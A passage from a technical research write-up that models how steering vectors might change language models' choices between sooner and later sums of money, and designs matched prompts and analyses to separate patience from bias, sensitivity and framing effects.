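L = s [ln(y/x) − ln((1 + k(d + T)) / (1 + kd))] + c

Log odds of 0 mean a 50 percent chance of choosing the later sum, and log odds of 2 mean about 88 percent. The expression in square brackets is positive when the later sum is worth more. As in the entry check, s is the choice sensitivity, but the constant c is now the later-option bias. Averaging over both orders of the options separates this bias from any preference for the first or second option.

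Suppose a chooser with k = 0.005 is offered $100 now or $150 in a year. The bracket is ln 1.5 − ln 2.825, or −0.63. If s is 3 and c is 0, L is −1.90, so the chance of waiting is 13 percent.

When the sums are payments, the better option is the one with the smaller discounted value, so the bracket changes sign:

L = −s [ln(y/x) − ln((1 + k(d + T)) / (1 + kd))] + c

The bias c keeps its sign, because it favours the later date whatever happens on it.

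*Willingness to wait covaries with endogenous variation in cortisol* describes a similar model, fitted to 24,277 choices made by people, that combines hyperbolic discounting with separate parameters for the logarithm of k and for decision noise. That model uses the difference between the two values, as is common, whereas the equation above uses their ratio. With differences, multiplying both sums by ten also multiplies the log odds by ten. A chooser who slightly favors waiting when the sums are small would then almost always wait when they are large, even though the indifference multiplier is the same. Using the ratio prevents this effect from being mistaken for a magnitude effect.

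The equation describes choices, not the process behind them. *A process model account of the role of dopamine in intertemporal choice* (Soutschek, Tobler and Schoenbaum, 2023) reanalyzed a drug experiment and found that people seem to compare amounts with amounts and delays with delays, instead of comparing two discounted values. The equation is consistent with this, because ln(y/x) contains only the amounts and the other logarithm contains only the delays. But it cannot fit a model that becomes less likely to wait as the extra money per day of waiting grows, so such a model has no k for a vector to change. Tak and colleagues often found weak or irregular trends of this kind in Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, and steering toward sadness did not reliably restore the normal pattern.

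Setting L to zero gives the indifference multiplier for receipts:

M = e^(−c/s) × (1 + k(d + T)) / (1 + kd)

A frame can enter the equation by multiplying k, so that the same wait lowers a reward's value more in one frame than in the other, or by adding a separate term, g, to the log odds. The predictions depend heavily on which of these happens.

### Rival hypotheses as changes to the equation

If the direction encodes patience, steering toward the long term lowers k and leaves s, c and g unchanged. If it encodes a bias toward the later option, the same steering raises c and leaves k unchanged.

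The answer-register hypothesis is harder to formalise. A strategic or preventive style pushes the answer towards whichever option a prudent adviser would recommend, so its effect on c depends on the offer. The effect would usually be positive for receipts, because waiting for the larger sum sounds prudent, but it might well be negative for bills, because paying promptly sounds responsible.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded an example that shows this kind of push can occur. While playing a heroin user, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for the same $54, and its answer included the explanation that delaying the reward "might help with impulse control". The push came from a persona, so the example does not show that a steering vector would do the same.

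One-word answers leave less room for style, and the style of a longer answer can be a poor guide to the choice. In the same role, Qwen3-4B produced a response that favored $14 today over $280 in 19 days and gave a reason, but ended with the answer "LATER". An experimenter who judged patience from the written reasoning would have got the choice wrong.

Under the semantic-association hypothesis, the frame term g would be positive for frames associated with the future and negative for frames associated with the present. *Framing Matters* (2026) provides some evidence that frames can have this effect on a model's activations. It used the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activations as if they were the last layer's and lists the words they favour. When a prompt stressed urgency, the late layers of a Mistral model favoured words such as "immediate" and "instantly". But the same kind of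 frame made a LLaMA model favour "Out", which has no obvious connection with time. An urgent prompt also already contains the idea of immediacy, so finding that idea in the activations is less surprising than finding an association between large sums and the future would be.

If frames work by association, a horizon direction probably has the same kind of effect as their words. Steering would then act mainly on c. The hypothesis doesn't specify how the two effects combine, so it doesn't predict what happens to the frame gap. If they add, the difference in log odds between the frames stays the same. If strong steering moves the activations so far toward the future that a few extra words make no difference, the gap disappears.

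Steering could also lower s, making the model less responsive to the offers. If c is zero, all choices drift toward 50 percent and the indifference multiplier stays the same. If c is not zero, that bias would have more influence as s falls, as a preference for a position does. With c at 0.5, reducing s from 3 to 1 lowers the measured multiplier by 28 percent, even with k and c unchanged. An experimenter who looked only at the multiplier could mistake this drop for greater patience.

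A vector could change several of these terms at once, and the equation may lack the term that matters. Soutschek and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with amisulpride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor. In 56 participants, the drug had no clear effect on the discount rate or on the consistency of choices. But a model that also used response times suggested that it made people more responsive to differences in reward size and altered their initial leaning toward one option. These two changes partly offset each other in the choices. Language models have no comparable response times, but experimenters can read their log odds directly from the output scores, which they can't do with people.

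### Short waits and smaller later sums

Patience changes the indifference multiplier M little at short waits and a lot at long ones, because k appears only in the product kT. A bias multiplies M by the same factor at every wait. In the table, the unsteered chooser has k = 0.005, and steering either divides k by ten or adds a bias that gives the same M at one year.

| Wait | Unsteered multiplier | Patience: k falls to 0.0005 | Bias: k stays at 0.005 |
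|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.005 | 1.0005 | 0.42 |
| 30 days | 1.15 | 1.015 | 0.48 |
| 1 year | 2.83 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 10 years | 19.25 | 2.83 | 8.06 |

An experimenter who tested only one-year waits could not distinguish the two explanations. With a one-day wait, the biased model would accept $42 tomorrow instead of $100 today.

Mráz and Shenk report figures that count against a simple bias. The ratio of the multiplier under negative steering to the multiplier under positive steering was more than 56 at ten years, but its median over the twelve delays was only 4.90. Suppose a pure bias multiplies M by a factor B under negative steering and divides it by B under positive steering. Their tested ratios start at 1, so the estimated multiplier can't fall below 1. At short waits, where M is already near 1, only the increase can be measured, and the ratio between the two steering conditions is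 about B. At long waits it can reach B². A ratio above 56 therefore requires B to be at least 7.5, and the measured ratio should then be at least 7.5 at every delay. The median of 4.90 rules this out, but it doesn't rule out a bias that is much stronger in the positive direction, where the limit at 1 would hide most of it.

Offers in which the later sum is smaller would remove that limit. A strong enough bias toward the later option would lead a model to choose $90 in a year over $100 now, but patience alone never would, because even at k = 0 the later sum is worth only $90. The grid in *Utility Engineering* includes such offers, since its later sums go as low as $500 and the immediate sum is $1,000.

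This test is most informative when the later sum is clearly smaller and the wait is short. With s at 3, a perfectly patient and unbiased model would still choose the $90 in 42 percent of answers because the two sums are close. It would choose $50 over $100 in only 11 percent. A long wait makes the test less sensitive to bias. At k = 0.005, c has to exceed 3.43 before the model favours $90 in a year, but only 0.33 before it favours $90 tomorrow.

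A model that accepts the smaller, later sum at every wait is much better described by a bias than by patience, even though steering might push k below zero, so that the model values a reward more when it comes later. A k of −0.00027 would make $90 in a year as good as $100 now. But to prefer $90 tomorrow, the model would need a k below −0.1, and at −0.1 the hyperbolic formula already gives meaningless values for waits of ten days or more.

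The delay pattern is less decisive if the bias itself grows with the wait. Gupta and Shenk found that models represent the length of a wait roughly logarithmically. If the push toward the later option depends on how far in the future that option seems, it might grow in the same way:

c(T) = β ln(1 + aT)

where β is the strength of the push and a sets the time scale. In the simplest case, a equals k, and the multiplier for a reward available now becomes

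M = (1 + kT)^(1 − β/s)

With k = 0.005 and β half as large as s, the multiplier is 1.0025 at one day, 1.68 at one year and 4.39 at ten years. A patient chooser with the same multiplier at one year would have 1.002 at one day and 7.81 at ten years. The two sets of multipliers are nearly indistinguishable up to a year, and neither would ever lead to a preference for a smaller later sum. There is no direct evidence that horizon directions produce such a bias, but the logarithmic representation makes it plausible enough that a rising effect of steering should not count as proof of patience.

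### Receiving and paying

Choices about payments distinguish patience from a bias toward later options, even when the bias grows with the wait. Suppose someone must pay either $100 now or $150 in a year. At a discount rate of k = 0.005, the later payment is equivalent to only about $53 today, so they postpone it. At k = 0.001, it is equivalent to about $110, so they pay now. Because a more patient person gives more weight to both future rewards and future payments, greater patience shifts choices toward later rewards and earlier payments, while a bias toward later options shifts both kinds of choice toward the later date.

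The table shows the percentage of choices that go to the later option when the options are $100 now and $150 in a year. The unsteered chooser has k = 0.005, s = 3 and c = 0, and the bias is just large enough to match the effect of patience on receipts.

| Change | Receives later (%) | Pays later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 87 |
| Patience: k falls to 0.001 | 57 | 43 |
| Bias: c rises to 2.18 | 57 | 98 |
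| Sensitivity: s falls to 1 | 35 | 65 |

With matched offers, half the sum of the log odds for receipts and payments is c, and half their difference is s times the bracket. A bias that grows with the wait also makes the thresholds for receipts and payments differ. In the example above, where β was half of s, the model would wait a year for 1.68 times as much money but would postpone a bill for a year even if it grew to 4.75 times its original size. For a patient chooser, both thresholds would be 1.68.

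Lower sensitivity resembles a modest increase in patience in this test, because both move the two percentages toward 50. But they have opposite effects on an offer that the model already tends to accept. The unsteered chooser would wait for $400 instead of taking $100 now in 74 percent of answers. Greater patience raises this to 96 percent, whereas reducing sensitivity s to 1 lowers it to 59 percent.

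Some evidence from people suggests that an intervention can shift choices about receipts and payments in opposite directions. In *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022) gave 302 cigarette smokers choices that each led to one, three or nine gains or losses over time. Grouping more outcomes into one choice increased the weight people gave to both delayed gains and delayed losses. They became more willing to wait for gains and less willing to postpone losses, as the patience hypothesis predicts for steering. The effect was larger for losses, so an intervention that gives the future more weight need not shift both kinds of choice equally.

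Stein and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagree on whether people's discount rates for gains and for losses are correlated. A language model could also have separate rates for gains and losses, and the vector might change only one of them. If steering made the model choose later receipts more often but didn't change its choices about payments, the vector could be changing only the rate for gains, or it could be changing both patience and a bias, with effects that cancel for payments. Offers in which the later sum is equal to or smaller than the earlier one would help distinguish these explanations.

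Loss wording may also have an effect beyond changing the sign of the bracket. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) described the same risky choices in terms of either what people would save or what they would lose. The six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often with the loss wording. These choices were about risk, not time, but an effect that large suggests that a word such as "pay" or "lose" could add a large effect of its own.

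People are not consistent about unpleasant outcomes either. *A systematic review of delay discounting among workers* reports that workers prefer to postpone losses and payments, as standard theories imply. But *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2013) points out that people sometimes choose to get pain over with, as though waiting for it were itself unpleasant. A model trained on human writing could have learned either tendency.

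A constant shift in the log odds from dread or the loss wording doesn't spoil the test, because it cancels when the experimenter subtracts the unsteered log odds from the steered ones. It would not cancel if the vector changed the dread itself. A horizon direction might do this, because a long-term style could make an unpaid bill seem more worrying.

The answer-register hypothesis is hardest to exclude here. If a prudent style adds 2.18 to the log odds of waiting for money and subtracts 2.18 from the log odds of postponing a bill, the results are 57 and 43 percent, the same as for patience in the table. The loss test rules out a push toward later dates but not a push toward responsible-sounding advice.

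A bill that shrinks with time can help distinguish patience from a prudent push, provided the wait is short. When the choice is to pay $100 now or $90 tomorrow, a chooser with any k of zero or more favours postponing. The patient chooser in the table would postpone in 58 percent of answers, but a model with k still at 0.005 and a prudent push of −2.18 would postpone in only 14 percent. If the $90 were due in a year, both would postpone in 78 percent, because the push has the same effect as patience at that wait. Another approach is to pair the styles with the opposite dates. For example, the choice could be between a reward for building a team's culture that arrives next month and one for emergency repairs that arrives next year. Patience would respond only to the amounts and dates, whereas a strategic style would favour the culture reward even though it comes sooner.

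The vector might also make the model give more weight to amounts without changing how it treats delays. In the equation, this would multiply ln(y/x) by a larger number but leave the logarithm containing k unchanged. The loss test can't distinguish this from patience, because either would make the model wait longer for more money and pay smaller bills sooner. A choice between two amounts with the same delay could separate them. Stein and colleagues used choices between $450 now and $900 now to check whether participants were attentive. Similar choices between closer amounts would show whether steering makes the model more sensitive to amounts. If the vector only increased patience, it would not change these choices, because both amounts are available immediately.

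### Where preferences reverse

For a hyperbolic chooser, the front-end delay at which the preference reverses depends on k. For $100 after a delay d or $150 a year after that, the two options are equally attractive when

1.5 = (1 + k(d + 365)) / (1 + kd)

Solving for d gives

d = 730 − 1/k

At k = 0.005, the chooser prefers the $100 until the front-end delay reaches 530 days, and the $150 after that. At k = 0.0025, the reversal comes at 330 days. When k is below about 0.00137, the chooser prefers to wait even if the $100 is available now, so no reversal occurs. If the patience hypothesis is right, increasing the steering strength should therefore make the reversal occur at shorter delays and then disappear.

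This prediction is precise, but a bias can produce the same shift. With k still at 0.005 and s at 3, a c of only 0.36 also moves the reversal from 530 to 330 days. The reversal point therefore shows that the later option has become more attractive, but it doesn't identify the cause.

The frame gap is more informative because patience and bias move it in opposite directions, even though they move the reversal point to the same day. For the unsteered chooser and a front-end delay of one year, the gap is 1.04. Halving k reduces it to 0.65, while the bias of 0.36 increases it to 1.18, because subtracting the same amount from both log multipliers reduces the smaller rate by a larger proportion.

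These predictions assume that the model discounts hyperbolically. If it discounts exponentially, like the models in *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, the frame gap stays at zero under both the constant-bias and patience explanations.

The bundled rewards that Stein and colleagues used are another way to check the curve. In their worked example, a chooser with k = 0.003 takes $450 now over $900 in a year. If each sum instead arrives in three equal yearly parts, the sooner bundle is worth $268.62 and the later one $307.25, so the chooser waits. An exponential chooser would not switch, because splitting the sums reduces both values by the same proportion. If a model switches to waiting when the experimenter bundles the rewards, and this happens at several reward sizes, the model is therefore more likely to be hyperbolic, and the front-end prediction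 then applies to it.

### How the scale changes the answer

The magnitude effect shows why the experimenter must choose a scale before deciding whether an anomaly has shrunk. Suppose a model has a k of 0.010 for small sums and 0.004 for large ones. Suppose also that the later sum is 2.5 times the sooner one, the wait is a year, and s is 3. The model then waits in 13 percent of choices between small sums and 51 percent of choices between large ones, a gap of 38 percentage points.

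Now steering divides both discount rates by ten. The model waits in 86 percent of the small choices and 91 percent of the large ones, a gap of 5 points. The discount rate for small sums is still 2.5 times the rate for large sums, so the magnitude effect remains. The gap in percentages has shrunk because the model now waits in almost every choice. Someone looking only at the percentages would wrongly conclude that steering had nearly abolished the effect.

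Converting the percentages to log odds avoids the compression near 0 and 100 percent, but that is only part of the problem. The table compares the measures for three kinds of steering. The bias is large enough to give the same percentage as patience for small sums.

| Measure | Unsteered | Patience: both rates ÷ 10 | Bias: c = 3.68 | Sensitivity: s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for small sums (%) | 13 | 86 | 86 | 35 |
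| Waits for large sums (%) | 51 | 91 | 98 | 50 |
| Gap in percentage points | 38 | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| Gap in log odds | 1.91 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 0.64 |
| Ratio of estimated rates | 2.5 | 2.5 | none | 2.5 |

A bias, greater patience and lower sensitivity all shrink the gap between frames in percentage points. A bias leaves the gap in log odds unchanged because it adds the same amount in both frames. Patience reduces that gap because the logarithm of 1 + kT becomes less sensitive to proportional changes in k as k falls. Patience and lower sensitivity both keep the ratio of estimated rates constant, but only patience lowers the rates themselves. Under the bias there is no meaningful ratio, because the model would accept a later large sum that was only 72 percent of the sooner one, which implies a negative discount rate.

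The prediction of a constant ratio assumes that steering divides both rates by the same factor. Human data give this some support. *Delay discounting and under-valuing of recent information predict poorer adherence* models the logarithm of the discount rate as a linear function of the logarithm of the reward, which fits data from several earlier studies well. The height of the line is a person's general level of discounting, and the slope is the magnitude effect. A vector that changed only general patience would lower the line without changing its slope.

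The prediction changes if the magnitude effect comes from a fixed cost of waiting. With a fixed cost of $34, which fits the answers of Thaler's respondents for $15 and $250, the frame gap between those sums is 2.0. If steering reduces the underlying discount rate to a tenth but leaves the fixed cost unchanged, the gap rises to about 2.7, because the fixed cost then accounts for almost all of the remaining discounting of small sums. In both versions the model gives more weight to the future and is more patient in this sense, so an increase in the magnitude effect would not refute the patience hypothesis.

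If frames instead add a constant push of their own, the gap between them in the logarithm of the discount rate grows as the underlying rate falls, because the push makes up more of the measured discounting. In Weber and colleagues' gift-certificate experiment, the multipliers were roughly 1.31 for delay and 1.15 for speed-up. If the frames acted by pushing the log odds in opposite directions, halving the underlying discount rate would give multipliers of about 1.19 and 1.04. The ratio between the multipliers would stay the same, but the frame gap in the logarithm of the discount rate would double from about 0.7 to 1.5.

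So no single scale is neutral for every anomaly. When a frame multiplies k, more patience leaves the gap in log rates unchanged and reduces the gap in log odds. When a frame instead adds a push, more patience leaves the gap in log odds unchanged and increases the gap in log rates. An experimenter who reports both gaps can see which pattern fits and is less likely to mistake a change of scale for a change in the anomaly.

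### Predictions for each anomaly

A bias toward the sooner option can produce the sign effect without any difference in discounting. Suppose a model has a single k of 0.001 and a small push toward the sooner option, with c/s at −0.1. For a one-year wait, the push raises the multiplier for receipts and lowers the one for payments. The estimated rates are then about 0.0014 for receipts and 0.0006 for payments, which resembles the human pattern. Steering that added an equal push toward the later option would remove the sign effect, and stronger steering would reverse it. If steering instead increases patience, lowering both rates by the same factor, the sign effect remains.

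A bias also affects subadditivity, because it applies once per question. If the experimenter splits two years into three intervals and multiplies the three measured multipliers, the product contains the factor e^(−c/s) three times, while the multiplier for the whole period contains it once. With c/s at −0.1, the product is 22 percent too high, and the model seems to discount more over the parts than over the whole. A bias toward the later option has the opposite effect. Changing k does not affect subadditivity, because the terms that contain it cancel when one multiplies the intervals together.

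For the hidden-zero effect, the semantic-association hypothesis makes a clear prediction about steering only if the pushes add. The date/delay effect is harder to predict under every hypothesis except a constant bias. A date might reduce the weight of the wait, which would change k, or it might add a push toward a particular year. Gupta and Shenk studied durations, and cite separate work in which models' judgements of calendar years were compressed logarithmically around a reference year. A horizon direction built from durations may not act on dates the same way.

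The last table gives the effect of moderate positive steering on an initially unbiased hyperbolic model, except in the first two rows, which concern single offers. For the anomalies, "grows" and "shrinks" refer to the frame gap in the logarithm of the estimated discount rate, except for subadditivity, where they refer to the difference between the parts and the whole. "Unclear" means the theory makes no clear prediction without further assumptions.

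| Test or anomaly | Patience | Later-option bias | Answer register | Semantic association | Lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive $100 now or $50 tomorrow | Still takes $100 | Takes $50 if the bias is strong | Unclear | Takes $50 if the push is strong | Moves toward 50 percent |
| Pay $100 now or $150 in a year | Moves toward paying now | Moves toward postponing | Probably toward paying now | Moves toward postponing | Moves toward 50 percent |
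| Front-end delay | Shrinks | Grows | Grows if the style ignores the added delay | Unclear | Unchanged |
| Magnitude | Unchanged if both rates fall by the same factor | Grows | Unclear | Grows if the pushes add | Unchanged if the frame multiplies k |
| Sign | Unchanged if both rates fall by the same factor | Shrinks, then reverses | Unclear | Unclear | Unchanged |
| Subadditivity | Unchanged | Shrinks, then reverses | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
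| Delay/speed-up | Grows if the frame adds a push | Grows | Unclear | Unclear | Grows if the frame adds a push |
| Date/delay | Unclear | Grows | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hidden zero | Grows if the frame adds a push | Grows | Unclear | Grows if the pushes add | Grows if the frame adds a push |

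## Building the experiment

Testing these predictions takes six steps:

1. Choose an open-weight model and build the steering vector.
2. Fix the layer and the steering strengths, using offers that the main test leaves out.
3. Write matched prompts in many different wordings.
4. Run the prompts without steering, with steering and under control conditions.
5. Estimate the switching point and the discount rate in each frame.
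6. Compare the frame gaps with and without steering.

Before any of this, a researcher can use existing data to find out whether the magnitude effect deserves a place in the experiment.

### Reanalysing the existing money answers

Mráz and Shenk pooled eight sizes of offer, with immediate sums of $30, $50, $70, $100, $140, $200, $600 and $800. The model answered the same 96 combinations of ratio and delay at each size, so a researcher with the raw answers can directly compare how often it waits across sizes.

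If the model shows a magnitude effect, the share of answers in which it chooses to wait should rise with the amount. To check whether chance could explain a rise, the researcher can correlate the eight shares with the logarithm of the amount, then compare the result with the correlations from all 40,320 ways of assigning the shares to the amounts. Shuffling individual answers would make a chance rise look significant too easily, because a quirk in how the model treats $70 could affect all 96 answers at that amount.

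The comparison should leave out offers with a ratio of 1.01. At that ratio, four of the later sums include cents, such as $30.30, and four are whole dollars, such as $808. Uneven cents make people more patient, so their effect would be mixed up with the effect of size.

To see what steering does to the effect, the researcher can fit the choice model at each strength and let k depend on the immediate sum x:

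ln k = a − b ln(x/100)

The parameter a sets the general level of discounting, and b is the size of the magnitude effect. If b is 0.3, the discount rate for $30 is about 2.7 times the rate for $800. A vector that divided every rate by the same factor would lower a and leave b unchanged.

Recomputing the published indifference multiplier for each size would be simpler but much noisier, because there is only one answer per size at each ratio and delay. A single odd answer at a ratio of 10 would change the multiplier at that delay by a factor of about 4.5.

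The repeat run, with five sampled answers per prompt, has 480 answers per size at strengths of 0, ±8, ±32 and ±128. The middle strengths are probably the most useful, because many answers at ±128 fall at the limits of the grid. All the prompts use one wording, which names the immediate sum first, so any effect would need confirmation with other wordings. If the shares are flat across sizes, the new experiment should use a wider range of sums or drop this anomaly.

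### Choosing the model and the training contrast

Qwen3-32B is the obvious first model, since Mráz and Shenk have already steered it at seven layers. A second model from another family would help, because most work on horizon directions has used Qwen models. Both models must pass the entry check.

The choice of training answers probably matters more than the formula that turns them into a vector. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built vectors from the same activations in three ways: a difference in means, the main axis of the paired differences, and the weights of a logistic classifier. In all three models, the difference in means was almost identical to the main axis and had an average cosine of 0.97 to 0.99 with the classifier's weights. When they took the training situations from a different source, the cosine fell to between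 0.65 and 0.82.

An experimenter therefore gains more from a second set of training answers than from a second formula. Mráz and Shenk's answers differ in style as well as time frame, while Gupta and Shenk's sentences control the style but differ in their date expressions. If vectors from both sets change the frame gaps in the same way, flaws specific to either set are less likely to be the cause. Steering with probe weights is still an easy extra comparison, since Mráz and Shenk trained several probes but used only the difference in means for steering.

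### Fitting a vector to the model's own choices

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built a vector from behaviour instead of contrasted texts. They offered Gemma-2-9B-Instruct two gambles at a time, each with its own chances of paying $0, $50 or $100. They kept the gamble that the model chose, replaced the other with a random one, and repeated this to form a chain of 3,000 choices. Gambles that the model prefers are kept for longer, so the share of the chain in which each kind of gamble is kept estimates how strongly the model prefers it.

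Zhu and colleagues then prompted the model to rate the appeal of each gamble in one word and recorded its activations. They used Lasso, a form of regression that favours small or zero coefficients, to predict the estimated liking from the activations, and took the regression coefficients as the steering vector. They built another vector in the same way from the highest price the model would pay for each gamble.

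Both vectors made the model choose risky options more often when added and less often when subtracted, while a vector from contrasted words had little effect. However, the comparison put the contrast method at a disadvantage by using single words such as "danger" and "safety" instead of full answers, which have worked for horizon directions. Zhu and colleagues also picked the best layer for each vector on the same four gambles they used to report its effect. In a smaller Gemma model, which always took the risky option before steering, all three vectors had negligible effects on these choices.

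To adapt the method to delay, an experimenter could run the chain on single payments, comparing, for example, $80 in 90 days with $120 in 400 days. A vector that predicts the model's preference for a payment might represent general attractiveness, including that of larger sums. Before fitting the regression, the experimenter should therefore remove the part of the preference that the amount explains, so that the regression predicts only the effect of the delay.

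A vector derived from choices about delayed money would be a useful comparison but a poor choice for the main test, because it could pick up anything that affects those choices, including a later-option bias. A vector trained on answers about roadmaps has to generalise before it affects money choices.

### Comparing the vector with a rival

A vector can outperform random vectors because of something it shares with related concepts. Xu and Sun devised the competing-target test to detect this. They built one vector for Kantian deontology, in which acts are judged by whether they follow the right rule, and another for act utilitarianism, in which acts are judged by how much welfare they bring about. They computed each vector by subtracting activations under a neutral instruction from activations under an instruction to apply the theory.

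A language model scored every steered answer from 0 to 1 for how well it applied each theory. The specificity of a vector is then

specificity = Y(v_target) − Y(v_rival)

where Y is the score for the target theory, v_target is the vector built for it, and v_rival is the vector built for the other theory. If the two vectors do the same thing, specificity is zero even if both raise the score.

On eight situations that Xu and Sun had not used to build the vectors, written instructions separated the theories well. The score for a theory differed by 0.74 to 0.98 points between the instruction to apply it and the instruction to apply its rival. The vectors hardly separated the theories, and average specificity was below the preset margin of 1/12 in all 18 main combinations of model, formula and positive strength. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had cosines of 0.85 to 0.90 with each other, so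 they were more alike than two vectors for the same theory built from different sources. Most of what they share seems to be a request to apply some ethical theory.

The scores are not very reliable, since a second language model's Kantian scores correlated with the first's at only 0.22 to 0.34. But the result doesn't rest only on the scores, because the rival vectors gave word-for-word identical answers in 5 to 31 percent of cases at the higher of the two main strengths. In the Qwen model, many of these answers also matched the unsteered one, which suggests that the steering was weak there. With stronger steering, one of the three models showed a small difference between the theories. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone passed the same test at twice their natural length (the length of the original difference in means), so a vector can pass if its contrast is distinctive enough.

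This problem affects a horizon direction less, because the direction is made by subtracting short-term answers from long-term answers, which should largely cancel a general request to think about time. Strategic style remains, because it is more common in the long-term answers. The best vector to compare with a horizon direction is therefore one that contrasts strategic and operational answers that have the same dates.

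The experimenter can then measure how much each vector changes ln k and how much it changes the style of free text. If the horizon direction represents patience, it should lower k more than the style vector does when both have the same length. If the two vectors lower k by nearly the same amount, the money results don't justify calling the horizon direction a patience vector.

### Splitting the vector into components

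Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, looked for separate concepts inside a difference-in-means vector. They paired each activation from one set of texts with a similar activation from the other set and took the difference. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference as a sum of a few learned directions, in this case about four out of 16. They tested what a direction did by steering with it and having a language model describe how the answers changed.

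Some of the components were surprising. For example, a vector built from unsafe answers contained directions for treating a request as illegal and refusing it. A horizon direction might similarly contain separate components for dates, prevention, strategic language and perhaps patience. An experimenter could run the money task with each component to see which ones account for the change in k.

The method needs a lot of data. Hiramatsu and colleagues sampled 8,192 prompts with responses from each of their datasets, while Mráz and Shenk built their vectors from 400 questions. Gupta and Shenk's nearly 14,000 sets of sentences are a more realistic place to start. The components also depend on the training sample, the number of directions and the autoencoder's random initialization. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main axes of a set of vectors, gave components that were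 about as consistent as the autoencoder's but had different meanings. An experimenter should therefore keep only components that reappear across several runs, and treat a label such as "patience" as a hypothesis to test.

### Fixing the layer and the strengths

If an experimenter tries many layers and strengths and reports the best, some of the apparent effect will be luck. Three of Xu and Sun's vectors, for example, met a preset standard of usefulness on four development situations, where each raised the target score by about 0.1. On new situations, all three slightly lowered it.

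The experimenter should choose the layer and strengths by their effect on responses to ordinary money offers, using wordings that do not appear in the main test and without looking at any frame gap. Sensible strengths might be the two that halve and quarter the average discount rate, plus their negatives. The strengths need not be large. At strengths up to 16, Mráz and Shenk's vector was less than 8 percent as long as the activations it altered. In every frame, the model must still switch between options within the tested range.

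The experimenter also needs to decide at which tokens to add the vector. When the answer is a single letter, Mráz and Shenk's method adds it only at the last prompt token, by which point the model may have largely made its choice. Adding it at every prompt token, as Zhu and colleagues did, would let it act while the model is still processing the amounts and delays. The experimenter can compare the two methods on the development offers and choose one before the main test.

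### One matched prompt set

The set below tests four anomalies with six versions of an offer. The amounts and dates are invented. Every prompt has the same form, for example:

"Today is 3 March 2027. I will receive one of two payments and can choose which. The payment is certain. A: $42 today. B: $63 in 240 days. Which should I choose? Answer with the letter only."

Only the second sentence and the options change.

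| Version | Second sentence | Sooner option | Later option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | I will receive one of two payments and can choose which. | $42 today | $63 in 240 days |
| Large sums | I will receive one of two payments and can choose which. | $2,100 today | $3,150 in 240 days |
| Loss | I must make one of two payments and can choose which. | $42 today | $63 in 240 days |
| Delay | I am due to receive $42 today but can switch to the other payment. | $42 today | $63 in 240 days |
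| Speed-up | I am due to receive $63 in 240 days but can switch to the other payment. | $42 today | $63 in 240 days |
| Date | I will receive one of two payments and can choose which. | $42 today | $63 on 29 October 2027 |

The experimenter compares the base version with the large-sums version to test for the magnitude effect, with the loss version to test for the sign effect, and with the date version to test for the date/delay effect. The experimenter also compares the delay and speed-up versions with each other. Only the date version needs to state today's date, but all six do, so that the extra sentence isn't a second difference between the versions being compared. The set can be extended to the front-end delay effect by adding the same wait to both options, and to the hidden-zero effect by adding "and $0 in 240 days" to the sooner option.

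Each version appears in four presentations, one for each combination of the sooner option's position (first or second) and label (A or B). If A always came first, a preference for the letter A would look the same as a preference for the first option. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that replacing the labels a and b with x and y had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 but made several other models less consistent, mostly when the prompt stated a horizon of one to five years. They counted an answer only if the same offer in the reverse order also produced a readable choice. The experimenter should do the same to keep the two orders balanced.

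The prompts also need many wordings, or templates. A template sets who is choosing, why the money is due, how the question ends, and everything else except the frame and the offer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues described their investment choice in eight ways, and for some models the share of long-term choices changed by more than 20 percentage points between descriptions. Some templates should make the model choose for itself instead of advising a user, so that the results don't depend on the adviser role.

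Paraphrases that keep the frame show how much of a gap comes from rewording alone. In *Framing Matters*, these baseline paraphrases scored 18 to 21.5 percent across three models on a measure of how far decisions shifted, compared with 36 to 47 percent for value-laden wording. Changes in format may also affect the gap. Chandramouli and Gernand found smaller gain-loss effects when models first read two cards of information, and note that the different prompt format may explain part of the drop. The six versions should therefore have the same layout and the same number of sentences in the same order.

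### Letters, written answers and reasoning

The experimenter can let the model write an answer or read the probabilities of the two letters. The probabilities are more informative, because they show how close the model was to the other choice. For each offer, the log odds of waiting are

L = ln P(letter of the later option) − ln P(letter of the sooner option)

averaged over the four presentations. If preferences for a letter or a position add a constant to the log odds, the average removes them.

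Probabilities and written choices can disagree. In Mráz and Shenk's test with pairs of text answers, steering at layers 44 and 48 had nearly the same effect on the average log probability per token (0.81 and 0.82), but steering at layer 44 moved the written choices more than twice as far. Those probabilities covered whole answers, and the disagreement may be smaller for single letters. The experimenter should still collect written choices for a sample of prompts in every condition, and check that the two letters together have most of the probability.

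Steering can change how many written answers a parser can read. When Mráz and Shenk sampled answers to the text questions at layer 44, their parser failed on 2.4 percent at a strength of −128, 6.6 percent without steering and 12.2 percent at +128. Dropping the unparsed answers could distort the comparison if the model tends to hedge when the choice is close.

The main test should use a fixed grid of offers, as in the entry check. During development, an adaptive search can help find the range the grid should cover. The grid could use twelve ratios from 0.5 to 60, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and four waits from one day to several years. To reduce the number of prompts, each template can use 12 of the 48 combinations, with three ratios at each wait, chosen so that every combination appears equally often across templates.

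The main test should run with the model's reasoning mode off. Once a model has written out its reasoning, its final letter is usually nearly certain, so the experimenter can't rely on the letter probabilities and has to sample many answers per prompt. Reasoning also gives a strategic style more opportunity to influence the choice. In Tak and colleagues' experiments with emotions, steering vectors gave the written reasoning an emotional tone.

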